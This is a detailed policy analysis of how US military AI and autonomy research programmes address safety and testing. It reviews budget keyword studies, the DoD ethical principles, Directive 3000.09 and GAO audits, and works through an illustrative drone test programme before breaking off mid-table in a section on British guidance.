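Konaev and colleagues searched the fiscal 2020 budget books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA, limiting themselves to science and technology entries (codes 6.1 to 6.3). They checked every description for keywords from two lists, one for autonomy and one for AI. The autonomy list included "unmanned", "robot", "swarm" and "human-machine teaming". The AI list included "machine learning", "neural network" and narrower technical terms such as "fuzzy clustering". An entry could match both lists.

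| Tier of the budget | All entries | Autonomy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program elements | 143 | 44 | 13 |
| Projects | 674 | 201 | 62 |
| Components | 2,312 | 789 | 287 |
| Components with the word "trust" | not given | 18 | 11 |

The autonomy list includes words that are very common in engineering, such as "algorithm", "automatic" and "predictive", so a component that improved the processing of sonar signals could count as autonomy research even if sailors made every decision. 198 components matched both lists, so the two groups together contain 878 different components.

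The word "trust" appeared in about 2 per cent of the autonomy components and 4 per cent of the AI ones. The researchers had reason to expect more, because the books contain many plans for human-machine teams, and people can trust a machine too little or too much. In their companion report, a strategic assessment, Konaev and colleagues describe experiments with a simulated robotic mule accompanying a squad of soldiers. Participants lost trust in the mule when it made mistakes, and still had less confidence in it after its performance improved. Studies in aviation found the opposite problem, with operators coming to accept a machine's choices without question when they could not work out the reasons for them. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) add that every AI system meant to complement human intelligence will involve some interaction with people.

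Still, a low count for "trust" is weak evidence about safety. Trust depends on what operators believe, and they can trust a dangerous machine. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, also from Georgetown's CSET, observes that defence researchers had mostly tried to "build trust into the system" by making it more reliable and easier to explain. A description of that work could leave out the word "trust".

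Konaev and colleagues closely read the descriptions of hundreds of programmes and found that "most don't mention safety and security attributes", by which they meant robustness, resilience, reliability, trustworthiness, traceability, explainability, interpretability or assurance. They declined to give a number or a sum of money because military writers use words like "robust" and "security" so often, and in so many senses, that a keyword search would have returned many false matches. Other experts, including some inside the Department of Defense, saw the analysis and largely agreed with it.

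### The exceptions and the recommendations

Konaev and colleagues named 14 efforts that did address safety or security, ten from DARPA and four from the Army, and said there were others like them.

| Programme or project | Subject |
|---|---|
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (DARPA) | Defences against deceptive inputs |
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | Safety guarantees for systems that learn |
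| Explainable Artificial Intelligence (DARPA) | Models that can give users reasons for their decisions |
| Foundational Artificial Intelligence Science (DARPA) | Theory of how well AI can perform and where its limits are |
| Machine Common Sense (DARPA) | Everyday knowledge for coping with unfamiliar situations |
| Lifelong Learning Machines (DARPA) | Systems that keep learning without losing old skills |
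| Learning with Less Labels (DARPA) | Training models on far fewer labelled examples |
| Mining and Understanding Software Enclaves (DARPA) | Using large collections of code to find and repair errors |
| Transparent Computing (DARPA) | Tracing activity inside computers to expose intruders |
| Accelerating Artificial Intelligence (DARPA) | Named without a description |
| Collaborative Research and Tech Alliances (Army) | AI for cyber security that resists enemy deception |
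| Explainable Intelligence (Army) | Software assistants that can explain their advice |
| Defensive Cyber Operations (Army) | Robust cyber security |
| Autonomous System Modeling and Simulations (Army) | Robust algorithms for self-driving combat vehicles |

This list is generous. Learning with Less Labels mainly saves the cost of labelling data, and Transparent Computing protects ordinary computers as much as AI. If the study applied the same loose standard throughout, a stricter reading would have found even more programmes silent. The list has no Navy or Air Force entries, although the study elsewhere mentions Air Force work on measuring how much airmen trust autonomous systems.

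In the strategic assessment, Konaev and colleagues recommended that research, development and test programmes emphasise safety and security at every stage of a system's life, from the first design to monitoring in service. They wanted the department to work with companies on shared problems such as automated driving, and to prioritise areas that companies had neglected when doing its own robustness research. For systems that go on learning in use, they emphasised traceability, so that people can follow how the system reached a decision. They also asked for more research on trust under operational conditions, and for training to teach units how their systems can fail.

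The review also recommended that the United States agree common safety standards with its allies and look for ways to cooperate with China and Russia on AI safety. It cited a wargame by RAND, a research institute, in which the players for the United States and Japan set their air defences to full autonomy to show China their resolve. When North Korea unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan, the defences engaged the missile and also fired back at North Korea, which made the crisis worse.

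The recommendations do not include a target, such as a minimum share of each programme's budget for testing, so it is hard to judge whether the department has followed them.

### Two totals for the same research

Konaev and colleagues did estimate what the department spent on autonomy and AI research as a whole. Their AI figures for fiscal 2018 to 2020, in billions of dollars, add up as follows:

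| | Components | Program elements | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Navy | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Air Force | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| DARPA | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Total | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

The maximum is the program-element figure plus AI work from elements that did not match the keywords. The first two totals agree only by coincidence, since the Navy's figure falls by $1.0 billion and DARPA's rises by $1.5 billion from one method to the other.

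The results can be odd, as in the Air Force's case. Its only program element that counted as AI was a fund for university research whose description lists artificial intelligence among many topics. None of the fund's six components contained an AI keyword, but the whole fund went into the second column, where it accounts for all of the Air Force's $481 million.

For autonomy, the three methods give $15.5 billion, $14.3 billion and $23.4 billion. Bloomberg Government, which also searched the later budget codes but used fewer keywords, found 222 AI activities in the 2020 budget, compared with 287 in the Georgetown study.

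The calculated share of AI money that goes to safety depends on which spending total is used. Assured Autonomy's $17.5 million in fiscal 2019 is 0.9 per cent of an average year's AI research spending on the lower total and 0.5 per cent on the higher one.

### How far the finding holds

A short budget entry may leave out safety work, and the authors may have missed some that was included. The 2019 entry for DARPA's HACCS programme included plans to limit its software's side effects on the computers it cleaned, but the programme isn't among the 14 exceptions. Konaev described the evidence as mixed. In remarks that CSET published, she said the data contained many references to the technical side of trust, such as testing and reliability, but too little consistency to call it a theme of military research.

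A mention of safety also doesn't prove that anyone worked on it. DARPA promised that its project on human-machine symbiosis would produce "trusted partners to human operators", but that phrase expresses a hope without specifying any work. The Army's phrase "robust autonomy algorithm development" could mean a year of trials with snow and camouflage, or only the development of an algorithm that works. If the team with the vehicle-spotting drone wrote "robust" in its entry but never flew over snow, a reader of the budget book couldn't tell.

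Programmes that mention safety probably made up a larger share of the money than of the programmes, because most of the named exceptions were DARPA's, and DARPA's AI components cost more on average. The Army had 155 of the 287 components, at an average of very roughly $8 million each over three years. DARPA had 50, at roughly $32 million each.

The review also did not cover the later budget codes, where most formal testing takes place, or the budget books of the Secretary of Defense's own offices, though both are likely to include safety work. HigherGov's budget summary *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* lists tools for AI assurance and safety testing among the office's aims for fiscal 2025 and 2026, but a repeat of the 2020 search would miss them.

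Some research may not need a safety task. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in 2025 against "lumping everything together", since software for personnel records needs different tests from a weapon. Many of the 789 autonomy components are presumably closer to personnel software than to weapons. The 2020 finding would be more informative if the review had reported separately on research that could lead to somebody's death.

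The reviewers could also have had two people judge a random 100 of the 878 components without using keywords. This would have estimated the share that mention safety to within about 9 percentage points. Publishing the entries on which the two disagreed would have shown how much the answer depends on how safety is defined.

No later count of programmes that mention safety seems to exist, so there is no public measure of whether things have improved since 2020. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* comes closest. Deltek, a market-research firm, searches the budget by keyword every year to find work in fields such as cloud computing, AI and cyber security. This helps companies find customers, but it doesn't show whether a programme that mentions AI also mentions safety.

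Despite these reservations, the finding is believable in its modest form. It is based on a reading of the entries that used a broad idea of safety, and people inside the department who could see more than the public books generally agreed with it. It is good evidence that managers did not routinely mention safety when describing their research, but weaker evidence about what happened in the laboratories.

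### Leaving it to the testers

Konaev and colleagues did not investigate why managers left safety out, beyond noting that the entries are short and public. One likely reason is that formal trials belong to a later budget code. Waiting is also economically defensible, because making an abandoned prototype safe protects nobody, and Konaev and colleagues expected many of the department's projects never to reach fruition.

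Suppose that a share *s* of projects reaches late testing, that fixing a fault during research costs *c*, and that fixing it in late testing costs *k* times as much. Early repair costs *c* on every project. Waiting costs *skc* per project on average, because only the survivors need the repair. Early repair is therefore cheaper when

*sk* > 1

If one project in ten survives, fixing faults early saves money only when fixing them late would cost more than ten times as much. Late repairs may not cost that much for a model the team can retrain in a week, but they easily could if the fault lies in the choice of camera and the factory has already built 500 drones.

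This calculation assumes that the late tests find the fault. By the 3/*p* rule, a fault that shows up once in a thousand flights will probably go unnoticed in a few hundred trials, and the calculation must then include the cost of an accident. The testers have also been short of money. In a 2023 study of AI in the Air Force, the National Academies called earlier testing "notoriously under-resourced" and concluded that AI would need much greater investment.

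Software that changes constantly has no obvious later stage for safety work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports a 2025 talk by Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan expected updates to arrive "in hours and days, not months and years", and wondered whether combat units would need their own qualified testers.

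CNAS (2024) recommended that developers build test requirements into a system's design from the beginning. Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) adds that operators should work alongside developers from the first stages. Neither recommendation requires a full trial for every basic-research project. For the drone, it would be enough at first to list what the model must never confuse and set aside some difficult photographs for testing.

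### Not knowing what to measure

A manager who wanted to require safety in 2020 would have had trouble specifying how much was enough. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) had reviewed academic work for a meeting of American and British officials and highlighted gaps that current research was not addressing. The USD(R&E) testing office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the department's methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging". CNAS found a similar problem with the department's ethical principles, because somebody has to turn a word like "equitability" into a quantity that testers can check.

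This helps to explain why a solicitation might set no pass mark, but it explains less well why one would include no safety task, because partial measures were available. Boeing required its taxiing aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, and GARD scored defences by the share of lost accuracy they recovered. A research team can report how often its model fails on snowy photographs before anyone has agreed on an acceptable failure rate, and those results would help officials choose a sensible one.

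### What managers get credit for

Research managers may have more to gain from a working prototype than from a list of its faults. The best public evidence for this is in GAO's February 2026 audit of the under secretary's office, which runs several programmes to build prototypes quickly. The office reports the share of prototypes that "transition", meaning that a military service adopts them into one of its own programmes. In fiscal 2023, 42 out of 50 transitioned, and in 2024, 11 of the 14 projects with results did. In the guide for one of the programmes, the desired outcome of every project is to deliver a capability.

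Under this measure, a prototype with an undiscovered weakness counts as a success once a service accepts it. If the team spends six months looking for weaknesses and finds a serious one, the project may miss its deadline or lose its customer. This gives the manager a reason to limit the search, even if they don't want to hide anything.

Wallin gave an example of what can go wrong when developers focus mainly on performance. DARPA's dogfighting AI had beaten a human pilot in simulation, partly with novel manoeuvres that excited its developers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Wallin said that when the AI first flew a real aircraft, many of those manoeuvres led the test pilots to switch it off. The safety pilots never had to switch it off during the mock dogfights of September 2023, so the team could evidently fix the problem once pilots were involved.

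But the figures come from three programmes in one office, and they don't show how an Army laboratory promotes its staff. A service can also refuse a prototype it considers unsafe, in which case the transition rate does reflect safety to some extent. HACMS, which included attacks on a helicopter in flight, showed that security itself can make a good demonstration. What managers get credit for probably matters a great deal, but there is little public evidence for this.

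### Specialists and companies

If DARPA is already studying deceptive inputs, the drone team may see no need to do the same. The Department of Defense has long divided research problems among separate groups. After the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven research priorities in 2011, the department set up separate working groups for machine perception and reasoning, teams of autonomous systems, cooperation between people and machines, and testing and verification (Department of Defense, 2018).

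This makes good sense for small projects. The average Army AI component had less than $3 million a year, which would not pay for both the research and a skilled red team. It is also wasteful for 50 teams each to invent their own way of testing a camera. Of all the explanations, this one best fits the 2020 study's findings, because the safety work identified was concentrated in a few dedicated programmes.

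The arrangement works only if other teams use the specialists' results, and the limited uptake of the tools from HACMS and GARD suggests that they often don't. Specialists also cannot do all the work centrally. The taxiing aircraft's monitor, for example, depended on the runway's width and the aircraft's brakes, so another team would have to work out its own limits. A drone team that relies on specialists therefore still needs a task in its own plan for applying their results, and the budget entries usually lacked one.

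Officials may also expect industry to handle safety, especially when the military buys commercial products. Defense One's *Pentagon leaders should have more control over services’ tech budgets, GAO suggests* (2026) mentions a Pentagon memo that favours existing dual-use technology, particularly software, over products custom-made for the services. Carmakers, for example, have their own strong reasons to stop vehicles from hitting pedestrians, and the Pentagon can benefit from their work.

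Companies have much less reason to study deliberate deception, such as a tank painted to look like a bus, so Konaev and colleagues wanted the department's robustness research to concentrate on problems that the private sector neglects. CNAS recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts of a product use AI techniques that are hard to assure, because testers could otherwise face "hidden AI" without knowing it.

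### Rivalry and secrecy

Competition with China gives officials a reason to hurry. Konaev and colleagues report that Mark Esper, the defence secretary in 2020, said the first nation to harness AI would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years". Shanahan warned in 2025 that this thinking could displace testing. If the United States rushes systems into service for fear of losing to China, it may discover in battle that they do not work as intended, when the enemy is also trying to defeat them.

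Competition with rivals should encourage work on security even where it discourages work on accidents. The best reason to make American models hard to fool is that an enemy may study them, and the Army justified its work on AI for cyber security partly as "counter-AI against near-peer adversaries". Competition also explains silence on safety better for a prototype due in the field next year than for basic research that may not lead to a product for a decade, and basic and applied research made up 229 of the 287 AI components in 2020.

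Secrecy is harder to assess. A public list of a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy, and part of the defence budget is classified. The White House budget office (OMB) releases funds in *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*, which has a classified attachment and notes that the sums shown may include classified programmes. Konaev and colleagues accept that managers are limited in what they can say in public.

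Secrecy may well hide important security research in particular programmes, but it is a weak explanation for hundreds of entries that don't mention reliability. If it accounted for most of these omissions, managers would be describing what a system is for while concealing that anyone is testing its safety, which would be a strange choice. A sentence such as "the project will test the model in bad weather" reveals nothing sensitive, and DARPA published GARD's scenarios and target scores. The department's own experts, some of whom presumably knew of unpublished work, also largely agreed with the 2020 assessment.

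### An office that has to persuade

Even a senior official who wanted every project to study its failures could not easily make the Army, Navy and Air Force comply. According to GAO's February 2026 audit, the under secretary's office has no power to certify the services' research budgets. Its officials told GAO that they receive only top-line figures and usually have less than two weeks to review them. One official estimated that the office's data collection captures 70 to 80 per cent of the services' technology projects. If that is right, a repeat of the 2020 review using the office's data would miss at least a fifth of the projects.

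The law that created the office gave it authority to set policy on how the department allocated research resources and to supervise the process. Congress removed that wording in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and officials say they have since had to rely on persuasion. For instance, they had little means of merging the services' overlapping work on navigation, even though Congress was interested in a merger.

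They have also tried offering money, through the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, which paid the services to develop prototypes that several of them could use together. Navy officials complained that the office chose projects that did not match the Navy's priorities. Army officials said they first thought the payments were extra, "free money", but later learned that the department would take an equal amount from the rest of their research budget. In 2025 the department proposed to cancel the programme. Payments for safety work could run into the same trouble if the money came out of research that the services wanted more.

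Under the *budget certification* that GAO recommends, each service would send its proposed research budget to the under secretary by 31 January of the year before the budget takes effect. The under secretary would decide whether each budget was adequate, and Congress would receive a report on any that was not. The Test Resource Management Center, which is part of the under secretary's organisation, already has this power over the services' test budgets, but the under secretary does not have it over their research budgets.

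The services opposed the change, while the under secretary's office supported it. Army officials expected delays, and Navy officials expected much extra work for little benefit, since their budget already goes through an 11-month process with several reviews. According to *GAO*, a news report on the audit in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the services wrote that more certification would "restrict autonomy to an unacceptable degree". Air Force officials also disputed that the services were withholding information, and told GAO that the under secretary's office already receives more data than its staff can analyse.

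Certification would not necessarily lead to more safety research. GAO was concerned with whether the services invest in technology that the whole force needs and get it into use quickly. An under secretary who cared mostly about speed could use certification to press for faster prototypes. DARPA, which the under secretary oversees directly, had most of the safety programmes that Konaev and colleagues named. But DARPA's programme managers decide most of what their programmes contain, so the safety programmes may owe more to the managers' interests than to the under secretary's authority.

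The under secretary's office has plans, or "roadmaps", for 14 critical technologies. GAO found that the office had never issued guidance on what they should contain, and that only three covered the workforce in detail. The department has agreed to write the guidance. As a smaller step that would need no new law, it could require each roadmap to explain how researchers will look for failures and weaknesses. This would at least give the services a common request to respond to, although a service that ignored the roadmap would still keep its money.

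## 2020 to 2024: what American rules ask of a research programme

Between 2020 and 2023 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, a plan for carrying them out, a toolkit for project teams and a revised directive on autonomous weapons. A manager who wanted safety work in a research programme could start from these documents. The rules become stricter as a system gets closer to firing at people, and at earlier stages they leave most decisions to the programme manager.

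### Five principles

The Secretary of Defense adopted the AI Ethical Principles in a February 2020 memorandum. They cover AI from design to use across the whole department, so they apply to early research. For each principle, the table adds one task that the team with the vehicle-recognising drone might take on.

| Principle | What it asks for | A possible task for the drone team |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgement and care, and remain answerable for the AI | Name the person who approves each new version of the model |
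| Equitable | Deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias | Compare error rates on buses from different countries |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and others can audit its data and design | Record where every training picture came from |
| Reliable | Well-defined uses, with testing for safety, security and effectiveness within them | State the weather and heights that the drone can handle, and test it there |
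| Governable | The ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch the system off | Let the operator turn off the model while the drone keeps flying |

Another team could read the same principles and choose much easier tasks, because the text contains no quantities, deadlines or required tests. The "reliable" principle also calls for testing within the defined uses, so a team that defines the use as clear summer days can skip testing in snow and still comply.

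### The 2022 plan and the toolkit

The department calls its way of applying the principles "Responsible AI". The deputy secretary set six priority areas for it in May 2021, and the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of June 2022 divided them into 64 lines of effort. The lines of effort were meant to produce the tools, processes and resources for applying the principles at each stage of a system's life. The plan also aimed to speed up adoption, arguing that trustworthy systems would overcome people's hesitation.

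According to GAO, the plan puts the department's AI office, CDAO, in charge of guidance and leaves the work to the armed services and agencies, which must find their own staff and resources. One of the first tasks they finished was appointing people to lead the remaining tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that GAO found 29 of the 64 lines of effort incomplete in April 2026.

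The plan assigns its tasks to offices, so research programmes mostly encounter it through what those offices produce. The main product for project teams is CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps them compare their projects with the principles and good practice, and track improvements. Any project, including early research, can use the toolkit, but none is required to. The DoD Inspector General (2024), in an evaluation of CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy, quotes the office's description of the toolkit as "a voluntary process".

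Testing guidance has a similar status. CDAO offers shared testing software through JATIC, and a 2025 guidebook advises people who test autonomous systems during development. Both help managers who have already decided to test, but neither requires testing.

The department has been slow to issue a binding instruction on AI. The Inspector General found one still in draft in June 2024, two years after the plan. CDAO received its charter that November. The department has not yet published a further directive defining what each service and agency must do. Officials told GAO in August 2026 that they expected to finish it by April 2027.

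### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012. The January 2023 revision expanded it from 15 pages to 24, adding the ethical principles and a flowchart for officials, as described in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

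The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but not to control it by hand. Once deployed, the weapon can operate on its own.

The rules cover weapons from design onwards but exempt unarmed platforms, such as a drone that only carries a camera. If the laboratory adds a missile, the drone becomes a weapon and the rules apply. It is *semi-autonomous* if an operator chooses each target, and *autonomous* if the operator chooses only a type of target, such as tanks, and the drone can attack any it finds.

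Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their behaviour to defeat the weapon. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must break it off or ask the operator. Engineers must also protect it against tampering and follow MIL-STD-882E, the military standard for system safety. The directive counts jamming, decoys and sabotage of a supplier as causes of failure, along with coding errors and confusing controls, so a team cannot treat a tank painted to fool the weapon as outside its work.

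Testing continues after the first operational trials. If engineers change the software, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. The directive also requires tests to confirm that a weapon's AI can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. These two requirements are hard to combine, because retraining restarts the count of trials under the 3/*p* rule, and a unit that needs a new model within days can't wait for 3,000 flights.

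Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. At the first review, the officials are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design reduces the probability and consequences of failure, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there are plans to test the weapon against enemy action. At the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the officials look for test results and a monitoring system.

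For the largest programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start engineering a product. For others it begins after the preliminary design review. This is roughly the start of budget code 6.5, so a team can spend years and tens of millions of dollars on research and prototypes before the directive's first review. A sensible team would use that time to prepare, but the directive does not require anyone to check that it does.

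Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they target equipment and not people. A missile defence system like Patriot would probably be exempt, though it would still have to pass the tests. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover testing.

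It is hard to know how demanding the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that no weapon was publicly known to have gone through one as of 2019, and that in January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

One passage does concern early research. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research priorities for autonomy in weapons, including new ways to test them and "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The department must therefore study testing somewhere in its portfolio, but the passage does not require any particular programme to include a testing task.

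### What still applied in late 2026

The department has kept the principles and the 2022 plan but changed the emphasis. In January 2026, a new AI strategy called for faster development and, according to GAO, "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. This definition concerns the terms on which companies supply their models and has little to do with whether the models work. GAO's October 2026 report still describes Responsible AI as the way the department puts the 2020 principles into practice.

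Directive 3000.09 also remains in force. The Congressional Research Service updated its guide to the policy in March 2026, again explaining that the United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would order the Pentagon to update the directive, and a Senate version contains fuller rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the new rules' path through Congress as uncertain.

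The people in charge have changed more than the written rules. Since August 2025, CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees DARPA and takes part in the first senior review of autonomous weapons. One official therefore influences much of the research, the guidance on testing it and the decision to develop a weapon from it. This could make it easier to add safety terms to research programmes, but an under secretary pressed to deliver quickly could also relax several checks at once.

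For the unarmed drone, all this leaves only the principles as a general requirement on AI. Leaving out safety work altogether would be hard to reconcile with "reliable", but the manager would not have to show anyone how the programme complied. (Ordinary rules on flight safety and computer security would still apply.)

### What a full provision contains

None of these documents sets out a complete provision for a research programme, but a reader can assemble one from the directive's requirements for weapons and the practices of programmes such as HACMS, GARD and TrojAI.

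The first part is a *hazard analysis*, which lists the ways the system could contribute to harm and rates how severe and how likely each one is. The team uses it to decide which errors to count, because an average accuracy of 95 per cent is little evidence of safety if most of the errors are buses labelled as tanks.

The team must also state the *operating conditions* under which it vouches for the system, such as weather, height and type of ground. Tests within these conditions show whether the system does its job. Tests outside them, where nobody expects good accuracy, show how the system fails and whether it detects that it is operating outside them.

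Research programmes need records of where their data and models came from because scanning a finished model for trojans is unreliable, as results from TrojAI showed. The records also need protection against changes, or an attacker who gets into the training set can alter them too.

Attack testing should be done by people who can design attacks for the particular system and its defences, as researchers in GARD's field had learned. An independent evaluator should run the tests with funding that the programme manager cannot divert, since a team that is over budget will be tempted to shorten them. The pass marks have to be in writing before the results come in, because otherwise people can find reasons to accept whatever score the system gets.

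The system also needs a stop function, which someone has to test like any other. Finally, the team gives later testers its evidence, including raw results, known failures and the exact software version. Much of this evidence will lose value when the model changes, but the hazard list and difficult test cases will still be useful.

### A drone programme, clause by clause

The following programme is imaginary, and its costs are rough assumptions. An Army laboratory has four years and $40 million to develop an unarmed drone that labels vehicles as "tank", "lorry", "bus" or "unsure". The first year is laboratory work, prototypes start flying in the second year, and the programme ends with a handover to an Army office that may buy the drone. The safety and security provision costs $6 million, or 15 per cent of the budget.

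1. Hazards ($0.3 million). Within four months, the team lists the possible harms and rates their severity and probability. The list must include a bus labelled as a tank and a tank labelled as a bus. The team revises it every year. If a list is late, the laboratory withholds the next quarterly payment of $2.5 million until it arrives.

2. Data and models ($0.6 million). The team records the source of all 200,000 training pictures and allows only named staff to change them. Two people who had no part in the original labelling check 3,000 pictures chosen at random. If the wrong labels come mostly from one source or share a visible feature, the team removes that source's pictures and retrains the model.

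3. Operating conditions ($0.1 million). Before the first flight, the team commits itself to daylight, no snow, a height of 100 to 300 m, and vehicles at least half in view. When the drone can measure that it is outside these limits, it must answer "unsure". If the team later widens the limits, it repeats the flight tests in the new conditions.

4. Flight tests ($1.2 million). Inside the stated conditions, the drone makes 240 passes over buses in year two and 1,200 in year four. Each time, it may label no more than three as tanks. The same flights cover tanks and lorries, and the drone must label 85 per cent of all vehicles correctly, so that it cannot pass by always answering "unsure". In year three, it makes 100 passes in each of four conditions outside the limits: snow, dusk, smoke and camouflage netting. It may be unsure as often as it likes there, but it may give a wrong label no more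 than ten times in each hundred. If it fails in year two, the prototypes stay on the test range. After a failure in year three, the team improves the drone's ability to recognise that condition or tells users not to fly in it. If the drone fails in year four, the laboratory hands over a report and no drones.

5. Attacks ($1.5 million). In year two, a red team has six weeks with the model, its code and its defences, and tries to fool it on a computer. There is no pass mark, but the developers must respond to every finding in writing. Early in year four, the red team covers real tanks with its three most effective patterns, and the drone makes 100 passes over each. If any pattern makes it answer "bus" more than 30 times, the developers have six months to improve the model before a second attack. After another failure, the handover report must warn that an enemy can defeat the model.

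6. Evaluator ($1.6 million). A separate organisation, with funds from another office, plans the tests and keeps its test pictures from the developers. The programme manager can comment on its reports but cannot change them. If the developers refuse it access, the test counts as a failure.

7. Stopping ($0.4 million). The operator must be able to switch off vehicle recognition without losing control of the drone. The evaluator tries the switch 300 times in varied conditions, mostly on the ground. One failure grounds the drone until the team has repaired the fault and completed a new set of 300.

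8. Evidence ($0.3 million). The team hands over the raw results, failed cases, hazard list, test software and a record of every model version. The laboratory keeps back the last $1 million of the contract until the evaluator has managed to rerun a sample of the tests from this material.

The final flight test comes after the attacks and repairs and uses the version the laboratory plans to hand over. Testing an earlier version would give the Army evidence about a model it would not receive.

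The sample sizes account for similarities between passes on the same flight. With ten passes over buses per flight and ρ at 0.1, the number of passes is divided by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 240 passes in year two are therefore equivalent to about 126 independent ones, and the 1,200 in year four to about 632. Two mistakes would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 5 per cent if there were 124 independent passes, and below 1 per cent if there were 628. Mistakes in the actual passes are also divided by 1.9, so three count as about 1.6, which is within the limit of two, and four count as about 2.1, which exceeds it.

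A model five times better than the required standard would still fail the largest test about one time in four, so the flight budget includes a repeat of that test. The planned tests inside and outside the operating conditions take 184 flights, and the repeat takes another 120. At $4,000 a flight, the 304 flights cost about $1.2 million.

An error rate of 1 per cent would still be far too high for a weapon that fired at anything the drone identified as a tank. Testing for 0.1 per cent would take ten times as many passes and 1,200 flights, costing $4.8 million. The research programme can reasonably leave that testing to the formal trials. It has to find out whether the drone is worth putting through those trials and give the testers a good idea of where to look for problems.

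The check of 3,000 labels is meant to catch careless work and planted pictures. If an attacker had added 300 wrongly labelled pictures of tanks to the 200,000 pictures, the random sample would contain 4.5 of them on average and at least one 99 per cent of the time. With only 50 planted pictures, the chance of finding at least one drops to about half. Some attacks use correctly labelled pictures, which this check would miss, so the records of sources matter even when the labels look right.

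The numbers for attacks are much less precise. A pattern that works in 30 passes out of 100 could have a true success rate of about 18 to 42 per cent. The clause bases the drone's result on the most successful pattern because an enemy would choose that one. Averaging all three would understate the threat if one pattern worked well and the other two worked poorly.

In years one to three, the team can lose money for missing documents or tests but not for bad scores, because tying pay to scores that early would encourage it to choose easy conditions and keep quiet about odd results. Bad scores restrict what the team may do with the drone, but they prevent a handover only in year four.

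### The burden on exploratory research

Many researchers would object to such terms, and those doing exploratory work would have a good case. A university group with a $300,000 grant to study how models learn shapes has no drone or operator and may not know how anyone will use its results, so a hazard analysis would be guesswork. Fifteen per cent of the grant is $45,000, which would not pay for the red team's six weeks. Small companies might decide that the contract was not worth the paperwork, leaving the field to large contractors with departments to handle it.

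Pass marks can also distort research. If a new kind of model is likely to do worse than the old one for two years before it does better, a manager who has to meet a pass mark will stay with the old one. The money spent on provisions also has other uses. The drone's $6 million provision is about three-quarters of what an average Army AI component received over three years in the 2020 study.

The usual reply is that the terms can expand as the work matures. Directive 3000.09 already applies this idea to weapons, requiring plans for tests "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended attack. The university group could just record where its data came from and publish the cases where its method failed. That might take a few days, and careful researchers do most of it anyway. A 6.2 applied research project could add a short hazard list and a trial on difficult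 pictures, with no pass mark. The full set of clauses would apply once somebody built a prototype.

It would be better to scale duties by what people are about to do with the system than by budget code alone. Units sometimes use prototypes in operations before the programme reaches the next code, as they did in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone team could have light duties while it worked with stored pictures, more duties before the first flight near people, and the full set before a unit took the drone on an operation, even for a short trial.

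Somebody would still have to decide when a project had crossed one of these lines. The programme manager knows the work best but saves money and time by calling it exploratory. In the drone's case, the evaluator could decide, with a right of appeal to the laboratory's director. This arrangement would need to be written into the clause before the first prototype was ready to fly.

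## Britain, the European Union, Australia and China since 2017

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 first requires senior review of a weapon just before formal development begins. Britain's newest rules apply from the earliest research and also cover unarmed systems. The European Union attaches conditions to grants, while Australia funded a research centre on trusted autonomy. China publishes so little about its defence research that outsiders depend on journal articles and procurement notices.

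### Guidance from the British laboratory

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of Britain's Ministry of Defence, explains its approach in a short guide, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021). It advises teams to build an assurance case from evidence about how they worked and how the product performed, and to try to make the system misbehave. Dstl warns that a team that finds no evidence against its own system probably hasn't looked hard enough.

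The guide starts with requirements, then covers computers, data and algorithms, and ends with the whole system and the other systems it will interact with. Some of the advice covers problems that are easy to overlook. For example, a laboratory may train the drone's vehicle-recognition model on large computers and then install it on a small chip that stores numbers less precisely. The installed model could then give different answers from the one the laboratory tested, so Dstl suggests running most or all of the tests on the chip that the drone will carry.

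Dstl also sorts the inputs that testers should consider:

| Domain | What it contains | Example for the drone |
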